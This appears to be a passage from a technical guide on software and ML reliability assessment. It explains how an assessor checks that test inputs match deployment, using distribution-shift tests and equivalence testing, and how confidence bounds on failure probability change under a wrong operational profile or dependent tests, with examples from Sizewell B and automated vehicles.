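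As with other hand-picked tests and repairs, the failures found in this search do not count towards an estimate of Q, and the retrained network needs fresh tests drawn from the operational profile.

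## How can an assessor check that test inputs match deployment?

Fresh tests support a confidence bound only if they follow the operational profile, and an assessor can check this rather than rely on the developer's claim. The developer's records are the easiest evidence to obtain. With a log from the field, the assessor can also compare class frequencies in the tests with those in deployment. If the log includes the inputs, the assessor can run statistical tests on complete inputs.

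### Records of data collection

Records of the test inputs should show where and when the inputs came from, how the developer chose them and which ones it threw out. An assessor can use these records to find a mismatch without any statistics. For example, pictures of pedestrians taken between May and August will contain no snow, however many pictures there are.

Assessors can also use records to find the cause of a difference that a statistical test detects but does not explain. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared road tests of automated vehicles from different weeks. It traced part of the difference to changed test routes with more U-turns, and part to temporary road changes that made the car slow down. A route log would have shown the extra U-turns before anyone ran a statistical test.

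But records can be wrong. The MNIST digits are supposedly split at random into training and test images, but *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found a clear difference between the two sets. Many of the most unusual images showed the digit six. The training sixes were rotated slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. The paper's check for harm suggested that the difference did not affect the classifier's performance, but a data sheet that called the split random would still be inaccurate.

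### What MLEAP found

EASA wanted to know whether applicants could measure completeness and representativeness directly. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied this and related questions in a two-year project called MLEAP, whose final report is EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). According to the project's slides (EASA, 2024), the team found more than 80 methods, selected about 20 and tried the most promising on aviation data.

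One team plotted a data set of pictures of damaged aircraft in a few dimensions, then added artificially altered copies and plotted it again. The points became denser, which the team interpreted as better completeness, but they covered a smaller area, which it interpreted as worse representativeness. Both interpretations are questionable, especially because neither plot included a sample from actual inspections for comparison.

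Counting the test pictures of each type of damage was more revealing. There were 522 of dents but only three of lightning strikes. Even if a network recognised all three, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability for lightning strikes would be 63%. An off-the-shelf tool that looked for blurred, dark and duplicate pictures found nothing wrong with those three.

The team had less success with speech. It tried four ways of turning recordings into numerical features, and none captured what the speakers meant. In the executive summary of *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that no method they tested isolates completeness or representativeness from the other factors that influence the result. They call the information "fuzzy" and say experts still have to interpret it.

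### Class frequencies in field logs

If a log records the class of each input, or something related such as the time of day, the assessor can compare the counts with a chi-squared test. Suppose the test set for the invented pedestrian detector contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them at night, and a log from the fleet contains 1,000 with 140 at night. If both samples had the same underlying night share, the best estimate of it would be 12%, or 120 at night and 880 by day in each sample. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four counts:

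400/120 + 400/120 + 400/880 + 400/880 = 7.6.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the assessor can conclude that the night shares differ.

If nobody has labelled the log, the assessor can run the network on both samples and compare the classes it predicts. The network will make mistakes, but they will be about equally common in both samples if the samples come from the same distribution.

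Inputs within a class can differ between testing and deployment even when the class frequencies match. For example, the share of night-time pedestrians who push a bicycle could triple while the share of night-time inputs stays the same. The log used for the comparison also has to be a representative sample of deployment, and a log from one pilot site may not be.

### The limit for rare classes

A log cannot show that a class never occurs. By the rule of three, a log of M independent inputs with none from the class shows, with 95% confidence, only that its frequency is below about 3/M. To rule out a frequency of one in 10,000, the assessor needs

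M = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,956,

or about 30,000 logged inputs. If one example turns up, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/M, and the assessor needs about 47,000.

The lower the claimed failure probability, the longer the log has to be. In the worst case, the system fails on every input of the missing class, which then adds at most 3/M to Q. With 30,000 logged inputs, that is a tenth of a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand. For a claim of one in a million, the assessor would need 30 million logged inputs to keep the addition to a tenth of the claim.

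The limit also applies only to a single class named in advance. Suppose deployment includes 1,000 different rare situations, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, so that together they make up 1% of demands. A log of 30,000 inputs has a 74% chance of missing any given one, so it will miss about 740 of them, which together account for about 0.74% of demands. Each missing situation is rarer than the limit of one in 10,000, but their combined frequency is about 74 times the limit.

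### Comparing whole inputs

An assessor can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Researchers usually compare deployment inputs with training data, but an assessor who wants to check a confidence bound should compare deployment inputs with the test inputs.

The simplest version tests one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test plots the share of inputs in each sample that fall below each value of the feature, then measures the largest gap between the two curves. With many features, some large gaps will arise by chance, so the tester divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the features. With 32 features and a 5% overall rate, each feature gets 0.16%. If each feature keeps the same distribution, this method cannot detect a change in how features occur together, such as the pregnant men in the hospital example.

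Kernel tests compare all the features at once. A kernel is a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is computed from three averages:

MMD² = average similarity within sample A + average within sample B − 2 × average between A and B.

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To decide whether that is large, the tester pools the inputs, splits them at random into two new samples and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original result exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, the tester reports a difference.

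A third method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The tester trains it on half of the inputs and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the samples are equally large and come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. The accuracy also measures the size of the difference. As Lu and colleagues prove, the best possible classifier has accuracy

a = (1 + TV) / 2,

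where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the frequencies that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. Any other classifier gives a lower limit on TV, apart from sampling error. With the driving software held fixed, their classifier reached 53.3% when it compared weeks in one region, and 66.5% when it compared regions in one week. So for some set of scenarios, the frequencies differed by at least about 7 percentage points between weeks and 33 between regions.

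All three methods work on raw inputs or on features that a network has learned. Learned features are easier to compare, but they discard information, so two different distributions of pictures can produce the same distribution of features. The choice of features can also change the result. When Lu and colleagues described each scenario with 64 numbers, they could identify which kinds of scenario had become more or less common between weeks. With 128 numbers, they still detected an overall difference but could no longer identify which kinds had changed.

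A pass therefore means only that this test, with these features and this many inputs, did not find a difference.

### How well shift detectors work

Rabanser and colleagues made the classic comparison of methods for detecting changes in test data, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the test images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often four methods detected a change, averaged over all the alterations, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

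| Method | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's class probabilities, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kernel test on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell samples apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used the outputs of the network under test, which an assessor already has, but it was poor at detecting changes in class frequencies. When the team removed some or all examples of one class, the method detected this 7% of the time with 100 inputs, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

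More recent detectors look for changes that harm the network's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which draws many plausible variants of a network's last layer and measures how far their answers differ from the network's own. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is unusually high compared with disagreement on familiar data. Detectron, an earlier method, retrains networks to disagree with the original on the new inputs while still agreeing with it on the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows the detection rates of five of the detectors with 50 unlabelled inputs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

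| Detector | Heart patients, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Tissue slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell samples apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Kernel test on learned features | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Network's class probabilities | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier test was the best detector on heart patients, but on the photographs it did worse than raising alarms at random. An assessor may learn very little from a pass unless they have first tried the chosen detector on a known shift of the expected kind. D3M's results on heart patients also had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

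Even with very large samples, tests can miss small changes or raise alarms on unaffected data. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results of Rabanser and colleagues to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average, then tested five methods on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial label to each row and changed how it depended on the other columns in part of the data. When the change was strong, a fast kernel test raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. It caught practically none of the weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of labels, since its detection rate over strong and weak changes together was only 40.2%. The one-feature-at-a-time test raised an alarm in every block, affected or not. The data included columns that work like serial numbers, which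 differ between any two stretches of data.

A detector can also be too slow to help. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three open-source tools on aerial photographs. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on photographs from another collection. Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 pictures generally worked better with larger groups, which take longer to collect on a drone. Methods that score each picture separately gave results immediately, but they ranked a shifted picture as more unusual than an ordinary one in only 71% to 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

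Finally, a detected difference may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of objects by viewing angle, and their tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier did just as well on the new angles. They suggest labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new sample and checking the classifier's answers on them.

### Why a pass does not prove a match

Suppose the fleet's log contains only 50 pedestrians, seven of them at night. The night share is 14%, as in the larger log, but the chi-squared value is now 0.8 and the test detects no difference from the 10% in the test set. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, is too low. If the true night share is 14%, the test detects the difference about 15% of the time with a log of 50 pedestrians and 87% of the time with a log of 1,000, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to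 keep the log short.

Unlike an ordinary test for a difference, equivalence testing assumes that the difference is unacceptably large until the data show otherwise. The assessor first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference. The pedestrian detector's miss rate stays below 0.5% as long as the night share is below 21%, which suggests a natural margin. The assessor therefore has to establish from the log, with 95% confidence, that the night share is below 21%.

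With seven of 50 pedestrians at night, the 95% upper limit on the night share is about 25%, so the short log fails. With 140 of 1,000, the limit is 16% and the log passes, even though the chi-squared test found a difference. Both results are right for this claim. If too low a share would also matter, the assessor must test the lower limit the same way.

Equivalence is much harder to show for whole images or driving scenarios. It requires an upper limit on the difference between test and deployment inputs. The accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart gives only a lower limit, because a better classifier might find more differences. The assessor also can't rely on collecting more data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that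 grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An assessor can in practice show equivalence for a short list of frequencies that matter, but has to argue for the rest based on how the developer collected the data.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Even when test inputs match deployment inputs perfectly, the error rate can differ if the correct outputs have changed. In the earlier example of concept shift, doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for a diagnosis. If 8% of patients have readings between the new and old thresholds, the error rate of a network that still applies the old threshold rises from 0% to 8%. An assessor cannot detect this rise from the readings and the network's outputs alone, because neither has changed.

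Pullu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on artificial data streams in which only the relation between inputs and labels changed. Tests that compared one input feature at a time found nothing in four of the five families of streams, and detected the change in the fifth because of a flaw in the data generator. Kernel tests detected every change, but only because the team had included the labels in the data.

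The same gap affects methods that estimate accuracy without labels. Many of them rest on a bound that Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out:

error in deployment ≤ error on labelled data + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy measures how much more the network can disagree with some other classifier of a chosen type on the new inputs than on the old ones. Calculating it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on the old and new data together, and estimating it generally requires labels from deployment. In the blood-pressure example, the error on old data is 0%, and the discrepancy is also 0% because the readings are the same. No single threshold fits both the old and the new diagnoses, so λ is 8%, which equals the entire error on the new data.

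A label-free estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same. The case for this assumption is strong for stop signs but weak for diagnoses, spam or fraud, where people change the definition or adapt to the classifier. An assessor can avoid the assumption by labelling a random sample of deployment inputs. If 299 sampled inputs produce no failures, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, without any comparison of distributions.

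### Testable learning under distribution shift

Klivans and colleagues take a different approach and ask when an algorithm can certify its own accuracy on a new sample. The algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from deployment. It either rejects the sample or accepts it and supplies a classifier, and it has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
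- **Completeness.** If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Suppose doctors diagnose a condition when a single reading is above a threshold, and the training data include a healthy patient at 139.6 and a diagnosed one at 140.4, with none in between. The threshold must lie in that gap. If only 0.5% of the readings at a new hospital fall in the gap, any threshold within it misclassifies at most 0.5% of those patients, even if they are much older and sicker than the training patients. If 20% fall in the gap, the algorithm rejects the sample. Unlike a two-sample test, the algorithm can accept a sample that differs from the training data in ways that do not affect the classification.

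For inputs with many dimensions, the algorithm can instead compare moments, such as the average of each input and of each product of two inputs. It rejects the sample if these differ too much from those of the training distribution, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels.

The method assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but it does make assumptions about the correct answers and the training inputs. In the basic version, the same rule must determine the correct answers in training and deployment, so the new hospital must use the same threshold. The rule must also be of a simple known type, such as a halfspace, which divides the inputs with a flat boundary, or a small decision tree. If no rule of that type fits perfectly, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Their efficient algorithms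 also need training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

That last assumption is hard to remove. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without any assumption about the training inputs, the task is as hard as some long-standing open problems in learning theory, even for halfspaces. The paper also shows that an algorithm can avoid this obstacle for halfspaces if, before seeing the deployment sample, it can request the correct label of any input it chooses.

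Completeness is also a weak guarantee because it covers only identical distributions, so an algorithm may reject a sample after a tiny, harmless shift. *Tolerant* versions, which *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also studies, are meant to accept small shifts. Stavropoulos points out that when no rule fits perfectly, the standard guarantee on acceptance allows three times the best achievable error, even if nothing has shifted. If the best rule errs on 2% of inputs, the guarantee may permit 6%. He proposes a stricter standard and proves that meeting it is closely tied to testing whether any classifier of the chosen type can distinguish two distributions.

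These algorithms certify a classifier that they have trained themselves, so their guarantees do not carry over to the finished neural network that an assessor usually receives. Camera images are also not Gaussian.

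## What happens to a confidence bound when the test profile is wrong?

An assessor who finds that the tests don't match deployment can often keep the test results and raise the confidence bound. The necessary increase depends on the worst-matched class of demand. Bishop and Povyakalo worked this out for nuclear protection systems, where engineers can simulate an incident but may be unsure how often it will happen.

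### The Sizewell B tests

The reactor at Sizewell B has two separate shutdown systems. The primary system runs on computers and the secondary one does not, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The nuclear regulator would not let the operator use the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the target failure probabilities as 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary.

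*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme of tests on a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The claim of one in a thousand is based on 5,000 simulated demands, and each kind of incident among them is a demand class.

Real incidents are usually too rare to count at a single plant, so engineers need another source for the classes and their frequencies. For a US test reactor, Brookhaven National Laboratory took the demand scenarios from an existing risk assessment, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

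### Deriving the bound

Suppose the system passes all nᵢ tests of each class i. If its unknown failure probability in class i is qᵢ, the probability of passing every test is

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … , with one factor for each class.

The assessor rules out every combination of q values for which this probability is below α. The confidence bound is the highest value of Q = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ among the remaining combinations, where pᵢ is the frequency of class i in deployment. This bound can be too low only if the true combination was ruled out. In that case the system's chance of passing was below α, so the method gives too low a bound with probability at most α.

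A computer can find the exact maximum, but an approximation shows what determines it. Since (1 − q)^n is never larger than e^(−nq), replacing one with the other can only add combinations, so the bound can only rise. Taking logarithms then turns the condition into

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

The right-hand side works like a budget, which is 3.0 at 95% confidence. Raising qᵢ by a small amount uses up nᵢ times that amount and adds pᵢ times that amount to Q. Each unit of budget therefore adds pᵢ/nᵢ to Q, and the worst case spends the whole budget on the class where this ratio is highest:

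Q ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the test shares match the deployment frequencies, pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N for every class, and the bound is the usual ln(1/α)/N. If they do not match, the bound is multiplied by S, the largest ratio of a class's deployment frequency to its share of the tests. S does not change with the confidence level, or with the number of tests if their proportions stay the same.

The Sizewell B claim left little room for such a mismatch. Its 99% bound of 0.00092 rises above one in a thousand once S exceeds about 1.09. For the claim to hold, a kind of incident that received 2% of the tests could make up no more than 2.17% of real incidents. At 95% confidence, the limit is 3.3%. For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the developers proposed 5,000 tests on the equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator, according to *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* by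 Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR. The 50,000 tests would support a bound of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence, but with just as little room for error in the frequencies.

The approximation is too pessimistic for classes with very few tests because it ignores that qᵢ cannot exceed 1. A class needs at least five tests to avoid this problem at 99% confidence, and at least three at 95%. A class with no tests adds its full frequency to the bound, since the system might fail on every demand in it.

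This cap affects one of Bishop and Povyakalo's warnings. They say that if a class has an estimated frequency of one in a million but its true frequency could be as high as one in 10,000, the bound could rise a hundredfold. That is true of a campaign with millions of tests. In a campaign of 3,000 tests, the class would probably not appear at all, and it would add about 0.0001 to a bound of 0.001.

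### Five classes and 3,000 tests

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the formula with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. If the test profile is right, the 95% bound is 2.996/3,000, or 0.001. They then suppose that in deployment class 3, which has only six tests, is ten percentage points more frequent and class 5 is ten points less frequent.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in deployment | Ratio |
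|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

The largest ratio is 51, so the approximate bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051. The exact bound is 0.040. With six passes in class 3, the zero-failure formula allows a failure probability of up to 39% in that class, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. A system that fails on 39% of class 3 demands and on nothing else would still pass all 3,000 tests one time in 20.

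The approximate bound is the same as if the assessor had kept all six class 3 tests and discarded tests from the other classes until the mix matched the new frequencies, leaving only 59. Miller and colleagues suggested discarding tests this way in 1992, but without a formal justification.

Errors of the same size in common classes raise the bound much less. If class 5 gained the ten points and class 4 lost them, the largest ratio would be 60/50, and the bound would rise only to 0.0012. An assessor should therefore judge an error in a class's frequency relative to that class's share of the tests.

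A formula that W. Ehrenberger published in 2013, ln(1/α) × Σ pᵢ²/nᵢ, can be badly wrong when the profile changes. It divides ln(1/α) among the classes in proportion to their use, although all the failures might be in one class. For the changed profile it gives 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound.

### Extra tests for rare classes

Testers can protect the bound by running more tests in the rare class. If a class's frequency could be higher than expected by Δp, it needs N × Δp extra tests. In the example this is 3,000 × 0.1, or 300. Class 3 then has 306 tests, and if it makes up 10.2% of demands, its ratio pᵢ/nᵢ is 0.102/306, or 1/3,000, which restores the original bound.

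But the ten points could go to a different class. The worst case is class 1, which would then make up 17.8% of demands with only 234 tests. Bishop and Povyakalo print a bound of 0.0022 for this case, but their formula gives 0.0023, which agrees with the factor of 2.3 in their text. Running 300 extra tests in every class removes this weakness too.

| Test plan | Total tests | Bound if class 3 gains ten points | Bound if the worst-placed class gains them |
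|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 300 extra in class 3 | 3,300 | 0.001 | 0.0023 |
| 300 extra in every class | 4,500 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Full protection against a wrong profile loosens the bound that a given number of tests can support. If the original profile were certain to be right, 4,500 tests in its proportions would give a bound of 0.00067.

Extra tests count only towards the class they belong to. If class 3 turns out to be as rare as expected, the campaign with 3,300 tests still has a bound of 0.001, because the other classes have no more tests than before. An assessor who entered 3,300 in the zero-failure formula would get 0.00091, which is too low.

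The extra tests must also be drawn at random from the demands that occur within the class. Littlewood and Strigini's rule against counting hand-picked tests applies here too, since 300 easy examples of a rare incident are poor evidence about the difficult ones. A developer may add the tests after the main campaign has passed, because the calculation depends only on the final number in each class. But any failure in the extra tests counts, however rare the class is.

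A precaution that takes fewer tests is to set a minimum number for every class. With 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to a campaign of 4,600. Five tests in 4,600 keep a class from being under-tested relative to its share of demands, as long as that share is no more than about 0.11%.

An assessor who knows almost nothing about the frequencies needs many more tests. If each of five classes could make up as much as half of all demands, each class needs 0.5 × 2.996/0.001, or 1,498 tests, for a 95% bound of one in a thousand. The total is 7,490, about two and a half times the number for a known profile.

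### When the frequencies are estimates

An assessor often has to estimate the deployment frequencies from a log. The simplest way to allow for errors in these estimates is to split the permitted risk of a wrong bound between the log and the tests. Suppose that only the frequency of class 3 is in doubt, and that two of 1,000 logged demands belong to it. This share is 0.2%, as in the original tests, but its 97.5% upper limit is 0.72%. At the same confidence level, the six passes in class 3 are consistent with a failure probability of up to 46%. The bound on Q is then 0.72% × 46%, or 0.0033, with overall confidence of at least 95%. This is more than three times the original bound of 0.001 because the log is so short.

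A Bayesian assessor instead gives the class frequencies a probability distribution and averages over it. Suppose the assessor initially treats every failure probability in a class as equally likely. After n passes, the expected failure probability in the class is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/8 for class 3. The expected Q is 0.0016 on the original profile and 0.0140 if class 3 gains ten percentage points. If the assessor gives the second profile a 10% chance and the original 90%, the average expected Q is 0.0028.

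This average is far below the worst-case bound of 0.040, but like an average over many sites, it does not limit the failure probability at any particular plant. It also depends heavily on the prior, because six tests can do little to change an assessor's opinion of class 3. An assessor whose prior was equivalent to 100 earlier tests with one failure would expect a failure probability of one in 106, not one in eight.

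*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets the assessor enter class frequencies as fixed numbers or as probability distributions. The method uses a range of priors and reports the highest and lowest results. It also uses evidence from related classes to assess a class with few tests. Peter Popov, a co-author, had published a Bayesian treatment of uncertain profiles with Roberto Pietrantuono and Stefano Russo in 2020.

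*More Agents, More Reliable?* shows how strongly results from one class of tasks can affect the estimate for another. Three language models each passed all of their 18 to 20 runs in one class, but the estimated upper bounds on their failure probabilities there were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. The differences came mainly from another class, in which the second model had failed 10% of its runs and the third 43%. Borrowing results across classes makes sense if the same abilities or the same code handle both. It is risky for a rare class such as hardware faults, which may depend on code that never runs on ordinary demands.

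The paper also gives a range for the expected frequency of each class. If m of M logged demands belong to a class, its expected frequency lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the prior. With s = 2 and a log of 198 demands, none from the class, the range is 0% to 1%. The true frequency can easily be above 1%, because the range covers only the expected frequency. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the same log.

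Uncertain frequencies matter less when the classes have similar failure probabilities. In the paper's main example, which has two classes, the estimated Q for a team of three models ranges from 0.036 to 0.062 when one class has a fixed share of 20%. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widens the range only slightly, to 0.029–0.067, because the two classes' failure probabilities differ by about four percentage points.

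### Rescaling by the code that runs

Engineers who cannot list all the demand classes may still be able to record which parts of a program run. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, proposed in 2002 to compare how often each segment of code runs in testing and in deployment. If rⱼ is the number of times that segment j runs per test, r′ⱼ the number per demand in deployment, and Lⱼ its length out of a total of L lines, the scale factor is

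S = Σ (r′ⱼ/rⱼ) × (Lⱼ/L), summed over all segments.

This is an average, while Bishop and Povyakalo's factor is a maximum. Bishop assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and averages over where the faults might be. In his example, a program has a main segment and two branches, each ten lines long. Tests take one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%, but in deployment the split is even. The rarely tested branch therefore runs 50 times as often in deployment as in testing, and the average ratio over the three segments is 17. An assessor who treated the branches as demand classes would have to use the factor of 50.

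Bishop's factor also rescales a bound for programs whose faults are fixed during testing. If a program starts with F faults and programmers fix each one as soon as it causes a failure, the chance of a failure on the next test after T tests is below F/(2.718 × T). With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this is 0.00044. Unlike the zero-failure bound, this one requires the assessor to estimate F.

Bishop tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a reactor. He ran 10,000 cycles with inputs drawn from a bell curve, which rarely produces extreme values, and six of the program's 140 usable segments never ran. The predicted scale factor for a switch to inputs concentrated at the extremes was 346. When he tested with uniform inputs, where all values are equally likely, the factor was at most 1.2 for the other distributions he tried. He also measured how often 12 known faults caused failures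 under different distributions. After switches between bell-curve and uniform inputs, the failure rates stayed below the rescaled bounds.

Spreading tests more evenly over the code therefore made the bound much less sensitive to a change of profile. Bishop still does not recommend giving up realistic tests, because the theory rests on strong assumptions and he evaluated it on only two programs. He suggests adding tests for the code segments that run least often. Bishop and Povyakalo later showed that their formula also works for code segments if the number of executions per demand replaces pᵢ.

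### Dependent tests

All the bounds from Bishop and Povyakalo's formula assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several reasons why tests may not be. One is that memory can carry over from one test to the next. Another is that inputs that cause failures are often close together, so a slowly changing sequence of inputs can cause one failure after another.

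Salako and Zhao describe this with one extra number, c, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If c equals Q, the tests are independent. If c is higher, failures come in clusters, and the probability of passing all n tests is

(1 − Q) × (1 − (1 − c)Q/(1 − Q))^(n − 1).

If a failure is followed by another with probability c, and the overall failure probability Q is small, n tests provide about as much evidence as (1 − c) × n independent ones. For example, a system with a failure probability of 0.001 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, but a 22% chance if half of all failures are followed by another. The correct 95% bound after 3,000 passes is then about 0.002, instead of the 0.001 calculated by assuming independence. If c is 1, the system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − Q, so a million tests provide no more evidence than one.

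Tests without failures cannot reveal c, because there is no failure for another to follow. Salako and Zhao therefore ask the assessor how likely dependence is, and apply conservative Bayesian inference. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

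Suppose an assessor wants to show that Q is below one in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that Q is no higher than one in 100,000, and thinks there is a 5% chance that failures cluster. The table gives the lowest confidence that fits these beliefs after n failure-free tests.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
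| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

After about 35,000 tests, further successes lower the assessor's confidence. Even a system with a failure probability of one in 100,000 should fail at some point in independent tests. The longer the run of successes, the more likely it is to have another explanation, such as tests that are all too easy or an oracle that misses failures. Salako and Zhao prove that with this doubt about independence, confidence eventually falls to zero for software that certainly contains faults. The opposite doubt, that a failure makes the next one less likely, has almost no effect.

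The result changes if the software might be fault-free. If the assessor is 75% confident that it has no faults, confidence rises towards 94% and stays there, because fault-free software passes any number of tests. Occasional failures can also help, because a failure followed by a success shows that the oracle can detect failures and that they do not continue forever. Confidence can then again rise towards 100%, although each failure requires many more tests.

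The falling confidence comes from a worst-case prior, and it is a reason to look for the causes of dependence rather than to stop testing early. Testers can reset the system between demands, draw the demands in random order, and check the oracle on a version of the software with known faults. Salako and Zhao's model links each test only to the one before, so it cannot describe failures that recur with the seasons or after an update.

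Dependence between tests is often obvious from how testers collected the data. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, three models each extracted hazard warnings for the same nine chemicals about ten times. Counting every run as an independent test put the best model's failure probability between 0.05% and 3.6%. Counting each chemical as one test widened the range to 0.4–34%.

Automated vehicles have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to intervene. In their invented log, six successive decisions come from a single approach to an obstacle, as the distance shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. They call independence "only approximate, at best" for such data.

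Dependence between tests matters most for rare classes because they have so few tests. If the six tests of class 3 came from only two incidents, with three nearly identical runs of each, the exact bound for the changed profile would rise from 0.040 to 0.079.

### What the classes can hide

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula corrects the frequencies of the classes the assessor has listed, but it assumes that the failure probability of each class stays the same. If the assessor had not known that class 3 was special and had counted it as part of class 2, the combined class would have 546 tests and make up 28.2% of demands in deployment. The largest ratio would be 1.55 and the bound 0.0015, although the system could be failing on 4% of demands. The formula would not account for the rise in the rare class 3 demands from 1% of the combined class in testing to 36% in deployment.

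The assumption can fail even when every class has the right frequency. Suppose class 1 consists of coolant leaks, and testers simulated only fast ones. If half the real leaks are slow and the system misses them all, it fails on 3.9% of demands, while the calculated bound is 0.1%. Rescaling by code execution would not necessarily help. Bishop concedes that a segment's failure rate can change while its execution rate stays the same, for example if the same code receives more of the values that make it fail.

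Assessors can reduce this risk by defining narrower classes. Salako and Muhammad restrict a claim to what they call an operational slice, such as city driving on a dry day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one version of the software. If the test profile is right, narrower classes do not weaken the bound, because it depends only on the total number of tests. If the profile is wrong, dividing a class can raise the largest ratio but cannot lower it, because the ratio for the whole class is an average of the ratios for its parts.

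If each class contained only one possible input, its ratio would be that input's likelihood ratio. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an assessor cannot calculate these ratios by counting and has to estimate them or assume a limit on them.

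## Can test results be reweighted to fit the deployment distribution?

The worst-case bound uses only the largest ratio between deployment and test frequencies. An assessor who knows all the ratios can also use them to estimate the failure probability in deployment from tests with a different mix of inputs. Pollsters do something similar when they give extra weight to young people's answers because a sample contains too few young people.

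### Weighting by class and by input

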